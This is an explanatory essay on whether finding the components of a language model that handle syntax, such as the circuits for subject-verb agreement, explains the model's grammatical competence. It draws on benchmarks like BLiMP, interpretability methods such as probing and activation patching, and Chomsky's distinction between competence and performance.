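# Does locating the part of a language model that handles syntax explain its grammatical competence?

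## What are grammatical competence and a localised component?

The words "The keys to the cabinet" can continue with "are" but not with "is", because the verb has to agree with "keys", the head of its subject, rather than with the nearer noun "cabinet". Speakers of English mostly get this right, and so do language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Nobody programs the rule into these models. They pick up whatever grammar they have by learning to predict the next word in very large quantities of text. In open models with up to about 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), researchers have found small parts that carry grammatical information, and altering those parts changes the model's grammar. These studies did not examine the largest current systems, so the findings may or may not hold for them.

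Grammatical competence is the general capacity or underlying knowledge by which a speaker or model distinguishes and produces grammatical sentences. Someone may know exactly which part of a model supplies the plural verb in one kind of sentence and still know little about the model's competence. How much locating that part explains depends largely on what "competence" means and what counts as a part.

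### Reading a preference from two probabilities

Given a string of words, a language model assigns every item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It does not output a judgement of whether a sentence is grammatical, so an experimenter who wants to find out which verb the model prefers after "The keys to the cabinet" compares P(are) with P(is). Suppose "are" gets 0.03 and "is" gets 0.005. Both are low because the sentence could continue in many other ways ("were", "in", "that"), but the plural verb is six times as probable as the singular. This ratio measures the model's preference for the plural.

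*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) explains why sentences of this kind make a good test. A noun like "cabinet" that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number is called an agreement attractor. Most agreement in ordinary text involves no attractor and is easy. When Linzen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the number of the verb from the preceding nouns alone, it was right about 95 per cent of the time on sentences from Wikipedia. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, it was wrong 40 to 46 per cent of the time, and a rule of agreeing with the most recent noun gets all such sentences wrong. A high score on average text is therefore weak evidence of grammatical competence. To succeed with attractors, a model has to identify the subject, at least approximately.

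### Minimal pairs and BLiMP

"The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ only in the grammatical property under study. Pairing inputs this way makes their probabilities usable as evidence. A grammatical sentence can be improbable because it is long, contains rare words, or describes something odd. In a well-made pair, these factors affect both inputs about equally, so the remaining difference in probability should come from the grammar.

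The standard collection for English is *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) had linguists write sentence templates, then used a script to fill them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. This produced 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, which they call "paradigms" and group into 12 "phenomena". (Later authors often use "phenomena" for the 67 sets instead.) A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50. The majority verdict of twenty crowd workers agreed with the intended answer on 96.4 per cent of the pairs sampled, but individual workers agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time, so a model can match a typical person while scoring well below 100.

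Three kinds of construction come up again and again in the search for grammatical parts, and BLiMP has an example of each:

| Construction | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Filler-gap dependency | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. |
| Negative polarity item | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. |

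The agreement pair is like the cabinet sentence but has no attractor. A filler-gap dependency is the link between a displaced phrase (the filler) and the empty position where a reader interprets it (the gap). In the acceptable sentence, the filler is "what", which comes early in the clause but is the object of "find", and the gap is right after that verb. If "that" replaces "what", the gap has no filler. A negative polarity item (NPI) is a word such as "ever" that is acceptable only in certain contexts, for instance under negation, as in "The truck hasn't ever tipped over."

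BLiMP compares the probabilities of two whole sentences, whereas the cabinet test compares the probabilities of two verb forms after the same opening. These methods can disagree. Warstadt and colleagues point out that a model might give "The cats are numerous" a higher probability than "The cats is numerous" merely because "are numerous" is a much more common sequence than "is numerous", even if it doesn't favour "are" over "is" after "The cats". Across many paradigms, they found that the methods mostly agreed. Comparing verbs is still useful for studying a model's inner parts, because it gives researchers one definite prediction to trace.

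A good score on one paradigm can also mislead. The models that Warstadt and colleagues tested in 2019 are long out of date, but they still illustrate the problem. They more or less succeeded in rejecting strings like "Brett knew what many waiters find the coins", where the filler has no gap, but failed on pairs like the one in the table, where a gap has no filler. A system that had grasped the relation between filler and gap should manage both. These models had learned something narrower than the rule a linguist would write down, and the first paradigm alone could not have revealed this.

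The templates have drawn criticism too. *BLiMP* acknowledges that the script sometimes produces implausible sentences ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but argues that both sentences in the pair are then equally implausible. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that implausible sentences are frequent and that the sentences vary little in structure. *BLiMP*'s argument answers the objection about plausibility fairly well, but doesn't address the lack of variety. That matters more here, because a part of a model that responds to a template could be mistaken for one that responds to a grammatical property.

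Models now do well on much of this material. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025 and found an average BLiMP score of 72 per cent. The best model equalled or beat the human score in seven of the eleven categories they compared. Median scores were above 85 per cent for every type of agreement and below 75 per cent for NPIs and several other constructions that depend more on meaning. The average includes many small and old models, especially relatives of BERT (a 2018 system that fills in missing words), so it does not show how well today's largest systems perform.

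### The parts of a transformer

Virtually all modern language models are transformers (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, "The keys to the cabinet" has five tokens, and so five positions. At each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a code for the token itself. A stack of layers then adds to these vectors, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. The seven open models examined in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues 2025) have between 22 and 48 layers and vectors of between 1,600 and 4,096 numbers.

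Each layer makes two sorts of addition. Attention heads move information between positions. Leaving aside some rescaling, what a head adds at position i is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · M xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j, M is a matrix that training has fixed for that head, and the weights aᵢⱼ, which sum to one, set how much the head takes from each position. The model computes these weights afresh for every input, and in a model that predicts the next word they are zero for all later positions. The other additions come from the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons that works on one position at a time. A neuron computes a single number from the vector at its position, its activation, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to it.

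After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into a score z, called a logit, for every item in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(z_w) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

The denominator is the same for every word, so it cancels in the ratio of two verbs' probabilities: ln [P(are)/P(is)] = z_are − z_is. With the invented figures above, this difference is ln 6, or about 1.8. Researchers often use this logit difference to measure how far altering part of the model shifts its choice of verb.

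In the cabinet sentence, the model has to predict the verb at the position of "cabinet", the last word it has received. The information that the subject is plural enters three places earlier, at "keys". Neurons cannot move it between positions, since each works within a single position. One or more attention heads must therefore carry it to "cabinet", directly or through the words in between, without letting the singular "cabinet" determine the verb's number. This follows from the architecture, but only experiments can show which heads do it and whether a few are enough.

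A component here is any identifiable part of a model, whether a layer, an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in its activations. A direction is a particular combination of the numbers in a vector, and it may represent a property such as "plural" even though no single number does. A circuit is a small set of connected components that together account for most of a model's behaviour on one task. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes one in Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. This circuit, which handles subject-verb agreement, includes ten neurons spread over layers 1 to 12 and one attention head, head 7 in layer 13, which carries the grammatical number feature to the position where the model predicts the verb. Other neurons promote or suppress particular verb forms.

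Localisation means showing that a behaviour depends on particular components rather than on the model as a whole. Kryvosheieva and colleagues draw directly on neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions that process faces by comparing the brain's responses to faces with its responses to other objects. A difference in response suggests that a component is involved but does not show that the behaviour depends on it. A neuron may react strongly to ungrammatical sentences and still contribute nothing to the choice of verb. To establish dependence, researchers have to interfere with the component and see whether the output changes.

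### Competence and performance

The term "competence" comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". People get distracted, change their plan halfway through a sentence and reach the limits of their memory, so their speech is evidence of what they know but reflects it imperfectly. On this view, linguists try to infer from performance the system of rules that a speaker has mastered, imagining an ideal speaker who is unaffected by distraction or lapses of memory. Experiments with minimal pairs make a similar inference when they treat a model's preference as a sign of what it has mastered.

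Chomsky used the term "generative grammar" for an explicit system of rules that assigns structures to sentences. He warned that such a grammar describes what a speaker knows and is not a model of a speaker or hearer. The steps by which someone builds or understands a sentence belong to the theory of performance. An attention head that carries "plural" from one position to another looks like one of those steps. But Chomsky also expected a reasonable model of language use to include the grammar as a basic component, so a mechanism of performance might still contain the grammar.

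"Competence" has two readings that are easily confused. On the capacity reading, competence in English is the ability to do things such as produce grammatical sentences and tell them from ungrammatical ones. The philosophers Anthony Kenny and Michael Devitt both hold that knowing a language is an ability of this kind, knowing how rather than knowing that. On the knowledge reading, competence is the knowledge that makes this ability possible. For Chomsky, this is a grammar that every speaker has internalised but mostly cannot become conscious of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates the difference with a cyclist. Equations of physics correctly describe how she rounds a corner, but she does not need to know them. Rules of grammar may likewise describe what speakers do even if speakers do not know those rules.

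Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, reconstructs Chomsky's argument that knowledge cannot be an ability, and the dispute that followed. The argument concerns an English speaker whose brain injury leaves the language centres intact but prevents their use, so that for a time he cannot speak, understand or even think in English. The effects then recede and his English returns without any relearning. Chomsky held that the man knew English throughout, although he had lost the ability to use it. Kenny replied that the man kept the ability and was merely unable to exercise it. Chomsky saw this reply as a verbal manoeuvre that invented a new sense of "ability" with all the properties of knowledge.

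Tsohatzidis sides with Kenny. His main example is a footballer, who cannot play while asleep but does not lose his skill every night and regain it every morning. Someone can therefore have an ability while being unable to exercise it, so Chomsky's argument fails to refute the capacity reading. The capacity reading may still need an account of the internal state behind the ability. The sleeping footballer presumably retains some lasting state of his brain and body, and one may ask what that state is and whether it has anything like the form of a rule.

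In ablation, a researcher removes a component's contribution and observes the damage. This puts the model in a position rather like that of Chomsky's patient. Suppose a researcher switches off an attention head and the model's accuracy on agreement collapses. The head may have held part of what the model knows about agreement, or it may only have carried intact information to the verb, in which case the model still has its competence but can't exercise it. Accuracy can fall by the same amount in both cases. There is also dispute over whether models have competence at all, on either reading, and whether a component could embody tacit knowledge of a rule.

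### Three things one might want explained

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Noam Chomsky*, Chomsky divides the study of language into what a speaker's system of knowledge consists of, how the speaker acquires it and how the speaker uses it. Similar questions arise about a language model, and each needs different evidence.

One question is how the model produces a particular output, such as why it favours "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". To answer it, we trace a chain of causes through the network for this input, from the vector at "keys" to the difference between the logits for "are" and "is". Research on circuits addresses this question most directly.

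One may instead want to know what the model can do across sentences in general. English agreement also holds when a relative clause separates subject and verb, when the verb comes first in a question, and when the subject is a noun the model has not encountered before. Explaining this wider ability requires showing which cases the same mechanism handles and where it fails. The filler-gap results in *BLiMP* are a reason for caution, since models succeeded on one set of sentences but failed on a closely related one. On the knowledge reading of competence, one must also explain what the model has internalised that makes the ability possible.

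One may instead want to know why the model came to have the ability. That depends on the training text, the learning procedure and the architecture, and the evidence comes from comparing models with different histories. In a simple comparison of this kind, Warstadt and colleagues retrained the same kinds of network on different amounts of text and found a difference that inspecting a single finished network would not have revealed. With each doubling of the text, the accuracy of an LSTM, an older type of network, rose by about six percentage points on reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" but by less than half a point on islands (structures out of which a phrase cannot move).

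Whether locating the part of a model that handles syntax explains its grammatical competence depends on which explanation we want. A well-tested circuit could explain almost completely why the model outputs "are". But it could explain how the model handles sentences in general only for the constructions people have tested it on, and it could leave open why training produced that circuit.

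## How do researchers find the parts of a model that handle syntax?

The method used to find a part of a model limits what that part can explain about the model's grammar. Graichen and colleagues counted more than 80 methods in the 140 articles they classed as mechanistic, meaning that they study a model's internal workings. Most of these methods are variations on a few operations. A researcher can try to read grammatical information out of a model's activations, or compare how its units respond to different sentences. To show that the model's grammar depends on a component, a researcher has to intervene on that component. Graichen and colleagues found interventions in only 19 per cent of studies.

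### Reading information out

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the vector at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" contains the number of the subject. She runs thousands of similar openings through the model, saves the vector h at the last word of each, and labels it singular or plural. She then fits weights w and a constant c so that

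P(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

matches the labels as closely as possible, and tests the result on new sentences. The language model itself does not change. High accuracy shows that the vector contains the subject's number in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

Repeating this at every layer gives a rough location. Graichen and colleagues found that the middle layers were the most common answer among the 56 probing studies that reported where syntactic information was easiest to recover. The studies usually described the information as stronger there, not as missing elsewhere.

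Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, extended probing from single properties to the structure of a whole sentence. Linguists often draw this structure as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The post that accompanied the paper, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" stands right next to "was", but in the tree it is four links away, while "chef" is only one link away. The structural probe looks for a matrix B that makes the distances between the words' vectors match these counts:

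d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors of two words. Training adjusts B on sentences that people have parsed, so that the squared distance between two words is as close as possible to the number of links between them. On a new sentence, the predicted tree is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance, and the probe's score is the share of true links it recovers. Hewitt and Manning found matrices that worked for BERT and for ELMo, a slightly older network, but not for their baselines, one of which gave each word a vector that didn't depend on the rest of the sentence. They took this as evidence that the geometry of BERT and ELMo implicitly contains whole syntax trees.

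But a probe is itself trained, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Identifying parts of speech involves 45 possible labels, so they created a control task by randomly giving each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels. "Cat" might get label 10 and keep it wherever it occurred. A language model cannot have learned these labels from text, so a probe that reproduces them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

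On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real part-of-speech labels and 71.2 on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 on the real labels and 92.8 on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. On a harder task, predicting which word each word depends on, this kind of probe learned the random version slightly better than the real one. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one ranks higher. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer, and a word's identity is often enough to predict its part of speech.

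A selective probe may still track something shallower than syntax. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes on BERT-large and on two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They then tested the probes on sentences built to vary one factor at a time. When adverbs separated the verb from its subject, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes also did worse on deeply nested links. At a depth of ten in natural text, they did about as well as a baseline that used distances between the raw activations, without a trained matrix. Given "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to attach the verb to both nouns.

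Some of these failures may come from the probes rather than the models. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which teaches a probe to favour short links. They also note that a linear probe would distort any structure that a model encodes non-linearly. The probes still recovered links far better than a baseline based on word order, and the predictability of the words had little effect on their performance.

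One result suggests that the probes and the models' predictions rely on different information. An extended probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link, did worse when the attractor had the same number as the subject ("The key to the cabinet") than when the numbers differed. Earlier research that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite found the opposite for language models choosing a verb, since an attractor with the right number makes them more confident. If the model used the same tree that the probe recovers, the two would probably make errors on the same sentences.

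In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of syntactic probe on each of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, then tested whether models with more accurate probes also scored higher on BLiMP. For the structural probe, the relation accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores and was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). When they divided BLiMP into 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement ("girls" with "themselves") showed a significant correlation. They doubt even that correlation, because the accuracy of a control probe that recovered only similarities in word meaning correlated highly with accuracy on irregular word forms.

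Comparing 32 models is a weak test, since models with similar BLiMP scores leave little variation to predict. Comparing individual sentences gives stronger evidence. For some of the most difficult agreement and filler-gap pairs, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. The two outcomes matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses.

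A vector in the residual stream can contain information that the model doesn't use. Each later component responds only to certain combinations of the numbers in the vector. Suppose a component computes w · x from the vector x, and the information lies along a direction d. Adding d to x changes the result by w · d, which is zero if w and d are at right angles. If that is true of every later component, the information has no effect on the output. A probe can still read it perfectly, because training can give the probe any weights that work. The grammatical number of "cabinet" is a likely example. A probe could probably recover it from the last position, but it must not determine the verb in a model that handles agreement properly.

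### Comparing responses to two sets of inputs

A probe usually draws on many units at once. To pick out individual units, some researchers borrow the functional localiser, the brain-imaging method of comparing responses to two kinds of input. For language areas, the two kinds are sentences and lists of non-words. In a language model, a researcher can record the activation of every unit on the two sets and compute a t-statistic for each unit:

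t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean activations on the two sets, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. A large t means the difference between the sets is large compared with the unit's ordinary variation. The researcher ranks the units by t and keeps a fixed share, for example the top 1 per cent. To study a grammatical property, the researcher can replace the sentences and non-words with the acceptable and unacceptable halves of a set of minimal pairs.

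AlKhamissi and colleagues used the contrast between sentences and non-words to select units in language models, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues build on their work. Switching off the selected units damaged the models' language more than switching off the same number of other units, which looks like the effect of injury to a language area of the brain. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) reject that comparison. A few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model. If the method happens to select those neurons, setting them to zero will harm language because it harms everything the model does.

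This objection has two halves, and I would not give them equal weight.

Ranking neurons by t-statistic, unlike ranking them by the raw difference in means, does not favour a neuron merely because its activations are large. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 20 multiplies the t-statistic's numerator and denominator by 20, leaving t unchanged. The ranking may still select a few neurons with large activations, so the worry about damage remains. Comparing the selected neurons with the same number of ordinary units will not expose the problem, because the ordinary units will seldom include any with such large activations.

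### Changing an activation

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a component's activation to zero. Hanna and colleagues object that activations are seldom zero normally, so later components receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training. If accuracy then falls, the component may have mattered for grammar, or the unusual vector may have disrupted the model in general. Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over many inputs. If half of those inputs have singular subjects and half have plural ones, the average keeps what the activations have in common and removes the difference between singular and plural. This disrupts the model less, but the average may still be unusual. A neuron whose activation is near 0 on half the inputs and near 4 on the other half has an average near 2, a value it never takes.

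Activation patching takes the replacement from a real input instead. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, describe the procedure in terms of a base input and a source input that differ only in the property under study. Here is an example for one attention head, with invented numbers:

1. Run the model on the base input, "The keys to the cabinet". The logit difference between "are" and "is" is 1.8, so the model prefers "are".
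2. Run it on the source input, "The key to the cabinet", and save the head's output at "cabinet". The logit difference is −2.2, so the model prefers "is".
3. Run the base input again, but replace the head's output at "cabinet" with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Read off the new logit difference, which is −1.0.

The input still contains "keys", but the model now prefers "is". Replacing one head's output moved the logit difference by 2.8, out of the 4.0 that separates the two inputs. Since the inputs differ only in the number of the subject, the head must be passing on information that depends on that number. If the difference had stayed at 1.8, the head's output at that position would not have affected the verb, even if a probe could read the subject's number from it.

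Patching reduces ablation's problem of unnatural activations but doesn't remove it. Hanna and colleagues say that patching avoids the problem because each activation comes from a real input. But in step 3, a singular signal from one head is combined with plural signals from the rest of the model, and ordinary text may never produce that combination.

Researchers turn these interventions into scores to compare components and models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* defines necessity and sufficiency using the agreement gap G. G is the log ratio of the probability of the base input's verb to that of the source input's verb, averaged over many pairs. For a single pair, G equals the logit difference in the example. Hanna and colleagues use normalised faithfulness, where m can be any performance measure. The numbers in the last column are again invented.

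| Score | Intervention | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the component to its average on the base input | (G_base − G_ablated) / G_base | (1.8 − 0.6) / 1.8 = 67% |
| Sufficiency | Give the component its activation from the source input | (G_base − G_patched) / (G_base − G_source) | (1.8 + 1.0) / (1.8 + 2.2) = 70% |
| Normalised faithfulness | Give everything outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted input | (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted) | (1.4 + 2.2) / (1.8 + 2.2) = 90% |

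A necessity of 100 per cent means that ablating the component leaves the model with no preference between the verbs. A sufficiency of 100 per cent means that patching the component has the same effect as changing the subject itself. The rest of the model keeps running during patching and may do much of the computation, so a sufficiency of 100 per cent does not show that the component could do the task alone.

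To measure faithfulness, researchers reverse the intervention: they leave the proposed circuit alone and corrupt everything else, usually with activations from the other half of a minimal pair. A score near 1 means that the circuit preserves almost all of the behaviour. A score above 1 suggests that the circuit leaves out parts that work against the behaviour. When faithfulness and sufficiency use the same measure and the same pairs, and the interventions replace whole components, faithfulness equals one minus the sufficiency of everything outside the circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses sufficiency because it is hard to say what should count as outside a single head.

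The measure of performance also has to suit the construction. After "The keys to the cabinet", one of the two verbs is wrong. But after a negative subject such as "No student", a sentence can continue with either "any" or "some", so the ratio between these two words says little about whether the context allows an NPI. Kumon and Yanaka instead follow the probability of the NPI alone across two inputs, one that allows it (A) and one that does not (B):

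log [P(any | A) / P(any | B)] + log [P(any | B, patched from A) / P(any | A, patched from B)]

If the patch has no effect, the two terms cancel and the score is zero, and the score rises as the patch carries over more of the context's effect. They also patch sentences about capital cities, such as "Paris is the capital of", where the model has to carry a fact over a similar distance. Without this control, they could mistake a head that moves any kind of information forward for one specific to grammar.

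Patching one component does not reveal which later components pass its effect on. Path patching isolates a route by changing what one component sends to another while holding other connections fixed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses a similar procedure to connect neurons at the subject with attention heads. Suppose that changing a neuron at "keys" moves the agreement gap by 0.8. The researcher changes the neuron again, but this time holds what a particular head takes from that position at its original value. If the gap now moves by only 0.2, then 0.6 of the neuron's effect went through that head. (These numbers are invented as well.)

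### Searching a whole model

Testing every component in this way soon becomes impractical. A model with 1,000 attention heads and MLP blocks has almost half a million connections, or edges, from an earlier component to a later one, and testing each edge requires a separate run of the model. Pythia-1b has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 neurons to test at every position.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges at once. For an edge from component u to component v, Hanna and colleagues give the estimated effect as

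ÎE(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥ m(s)

Here s is the original (clean) input, zᵤ is u's output on it, and z′ᵤ is u's output on the corrupted input. The gradient ∇ᵥ m(s) measures how quickly the performance measure changes as each number in v's input changes. The formula multiplies the change in u's output by this gradient. Suppose u's output has two numbers, which change by −1.0 and 0.5, and the corresponding gradient values are 1.2 and 0.4. The estimated effect is (−1.0 × 1.2) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −1.0, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.0. For a given pair of inputs, two forward runs and one backward run, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every edge.

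The estimate treats the model as if it were a straight line around the clean input. If the performance measure is flat there but falls steeply further on, the gradient is close to zero and EAP misses an important edge. Its integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average over K points on the way from the clean input s to the corrupted input s′:

ÎE(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥ m(s + (k/K)(s′ − s))

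where k runs from 1 to K and the arithmetic applies to the vectors that encode the tokens. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of the estimate, so that edges working against the correct answer also enter the circuit. They then look for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that gives a faithfulness of at least 85 per cent. The estimates are better at putting edges in order than at measuring their effects, so the final test of a circuit still relies on real interventions.

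Relevance patching (RelP) uses a related calculation to find individual neurons. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a neuron's score is its activation v on the base input multiplied by the gradient of the agreement gap, averaged over many pairs:

RelP = average of v × ∂m/∂v

The gradient comes from a simplified copy of the model that fixes each non-linear operation at its value from the forward run, which makes the result less noisy. The score estimates how much the gap would change if the neuron's activation fell to zero. A positive score means the neuron pushes the model towards the verb that agrees with the subject.

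The study uses these scores only to pick candidate neurons. It ranks neurons on 400 minimal pairs, then applies real interventions to 192 different pairs, adding neurons in rank order until the set is at least 50 per cent necessary and 50 per cent sufficient. The number of neurons needed measures how concentrated the mechanism is.

### Finding directions instead of units

A model may represent a property along a direction that involves many neurons, none of which matters much alone. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such a direction by training. In its one-dimensional form, it replaces the base vector h_b with

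h_b + (a · h_s − a · h_b) a

where h_s is the vector from the source input and a is a direction of length one. The formula removes the base input's value along a, inserts the source input's value, and leaves everything at right angles to a untouched. If a encodes the subject's number, the intervention turns a plural into a singular without disturbing, for instance, the information that the last word was "cabinet". Training adjusts a until the model, given the base input, predicts the source input's verb as often as possible.

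A linear probe also yields a direction, but it is trained to predict a label, whereas DAS trains a direction to change the model's output. A successful DAS direction therefore has a causal effect by construction. However, training may find a direction that works only for the words and sentence types in the training data. Kumon and Yanaka consider this a serious risk, and find that DAS is less reliable than activation patching on new kinds of sentences.

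*CausalGym* (2024), by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, is a benchmark that compares causal methods such as DAS on linguistic tasks. It measures an intervention by how far it shifts the log ratio between two possible next words, which in the patching example would be 1.8 − (−1.0) = 2.8. This is the numerator of the sufficiency formula, without the division, so the score depends on how strongly the model originally preferred the right word. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* later took its sentence templates from CausalGym, and Kumon and Yanaka adapted the measure for NPIs.

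DAS finds a direction for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large collection of directions without any grammatical labels. It is a separate network trained to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum:

h ≈ c + Σₖ fₖ dₖ

Here c is a constant vector, the dₖ are the learned directions, often called features, and the fₖ measure how strongly each one is present. Training keeps nearly all the fₖ at zero for any given input, which researchers hope will make each feature correspond to something a person can interpret, such as "plural noun". Marks and colleagues (2025) built sparse feature circuits, whose parts are these features instead of heads or neurons. Their circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b had fewer than 250 parts.

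The autoencoder's rebuilt vector only approximates the original, so a circuit of features is partly a product of the autoencoder. The autoencoder may not be needed to get a small circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reports that later work by Arora and colleagues (2026) obtained circuits just as sparse from the model's own neurons.

### What researchers have studied with these methods

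Researchers have applied these methods unevenly across languages and models. Graichen and colleagues found that 69 per cent of the articles they reviewed dealt only with English, and that 58 per cent of all results came from BERT and its variants. Probing has declined, perhaps because researchers have become more aware of its limits. The number of probing studies on BERT-like models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique appeared.

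Researchers have mostly studied parts of speech, dependency structure, agreement and word order, with much less work on filler-gap dependencies, negative polarity items and other constructions closer to meaning. Of the 140 mechanistic articles, 79 per cent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, but this figure is based on the authors' own assessments, and journals and conferences tend to favour positive results. When Graichen and colleagues tried to compare findings by method and construction, the groups were too small and varied for a straightforward synthesis.

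Hanna and colleagues also had to limit model size, using models of 2 to 8 billion parameters because their circuit-finding methods needed too much memory and computation for larger ones. They chose tasks that the models could already do, since a model that fails at a task may have no mechanism for researchers to find. Agreement meets all these requirements unusually well. Changing one word in the input produces a minimal pair, and the next word shows whether the intervention worked. The best-understood circuits may therefore be those for constructions that suit the methods, and these constructions need not be typical of grammar as a whole.

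## How does a model make verbs agree with their subjects?

To make a verb agree with its subject, a model has to register the subject's number, carry it to the verb, and rank the matching verb forms above the others. Researchers had traced this whole process in an LSTM by 2019, but a comparably detailed account of a transformer came only in 2026.

### Number units in an LSTM

An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time. It has no attention heads to fetch information from earlier words, so it must hold in memory whatever it will need later. Each unit has a memory cell, and the network updates the cell's value C at every word t:

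C_t = f_t · C_{t−1} + i_t · C̃_t

Here C̃_t is a new candidate value, and the forget gate f_t and the input gate i_t are numbers between 0 and 1. If f_t is close to 1 and i_t is close to 0, the cell keeps its old value whatever the current word is. A unit could therefore store the grammatical number of "keys" by opening its input gate at that word and keeping it shut until the verb.

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found two units that work in almost exactly this way. They set each of the 1,300 units in a network trained on Wikipedia to zero in turn. Zeroing unit 776 impaired agreement only with plural subjects. Accuracy on sentences such as "The boys near the car greet the guy" fell from 92 to 48 per cent, about the level of guessing. Zeroing unit 988 impaired agreement only with singular subjects, and accuracy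 on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy" fell from 87 to 54 per cent.

The gates need a signal for when to keep the stored number. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure by training a regression to predict how many phrases are still open at each word. One of the units with the largest weights, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb and then drops abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its connections to both number units are exceptionally strong compared with those from other units, and they push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0.

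The evidence for this control signal is less direct than that for the number units, since it comes mainly from the weights and the timing of the activity. Switching off the structure-tracking units as a group lowered accuracy when a noun came between the subject and verb. But 776 and 988 were the only single units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to chance. Removing unit 1150 should have done the same if it alone controlled their gates.

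The network also has a cruder system, in which ten other units carry the number of the most recent noun. This is enough to get the verb right in "The boy greets the guy", and ablating any single unit did little harm to such sentences. When the network produced the wrong verb after an attractor, the two long-range units had usually still stored the right number, so Lakretz and colleagues suspect interference from the cruder units. Such an error looks more like a failure of performance than a gap in competence. The network has only one long-range unit for each number, so it might also make errors when one dependency sits inside another, a case Lakretz and colleagues took up later in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020).

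### Neurons and heads in transformers

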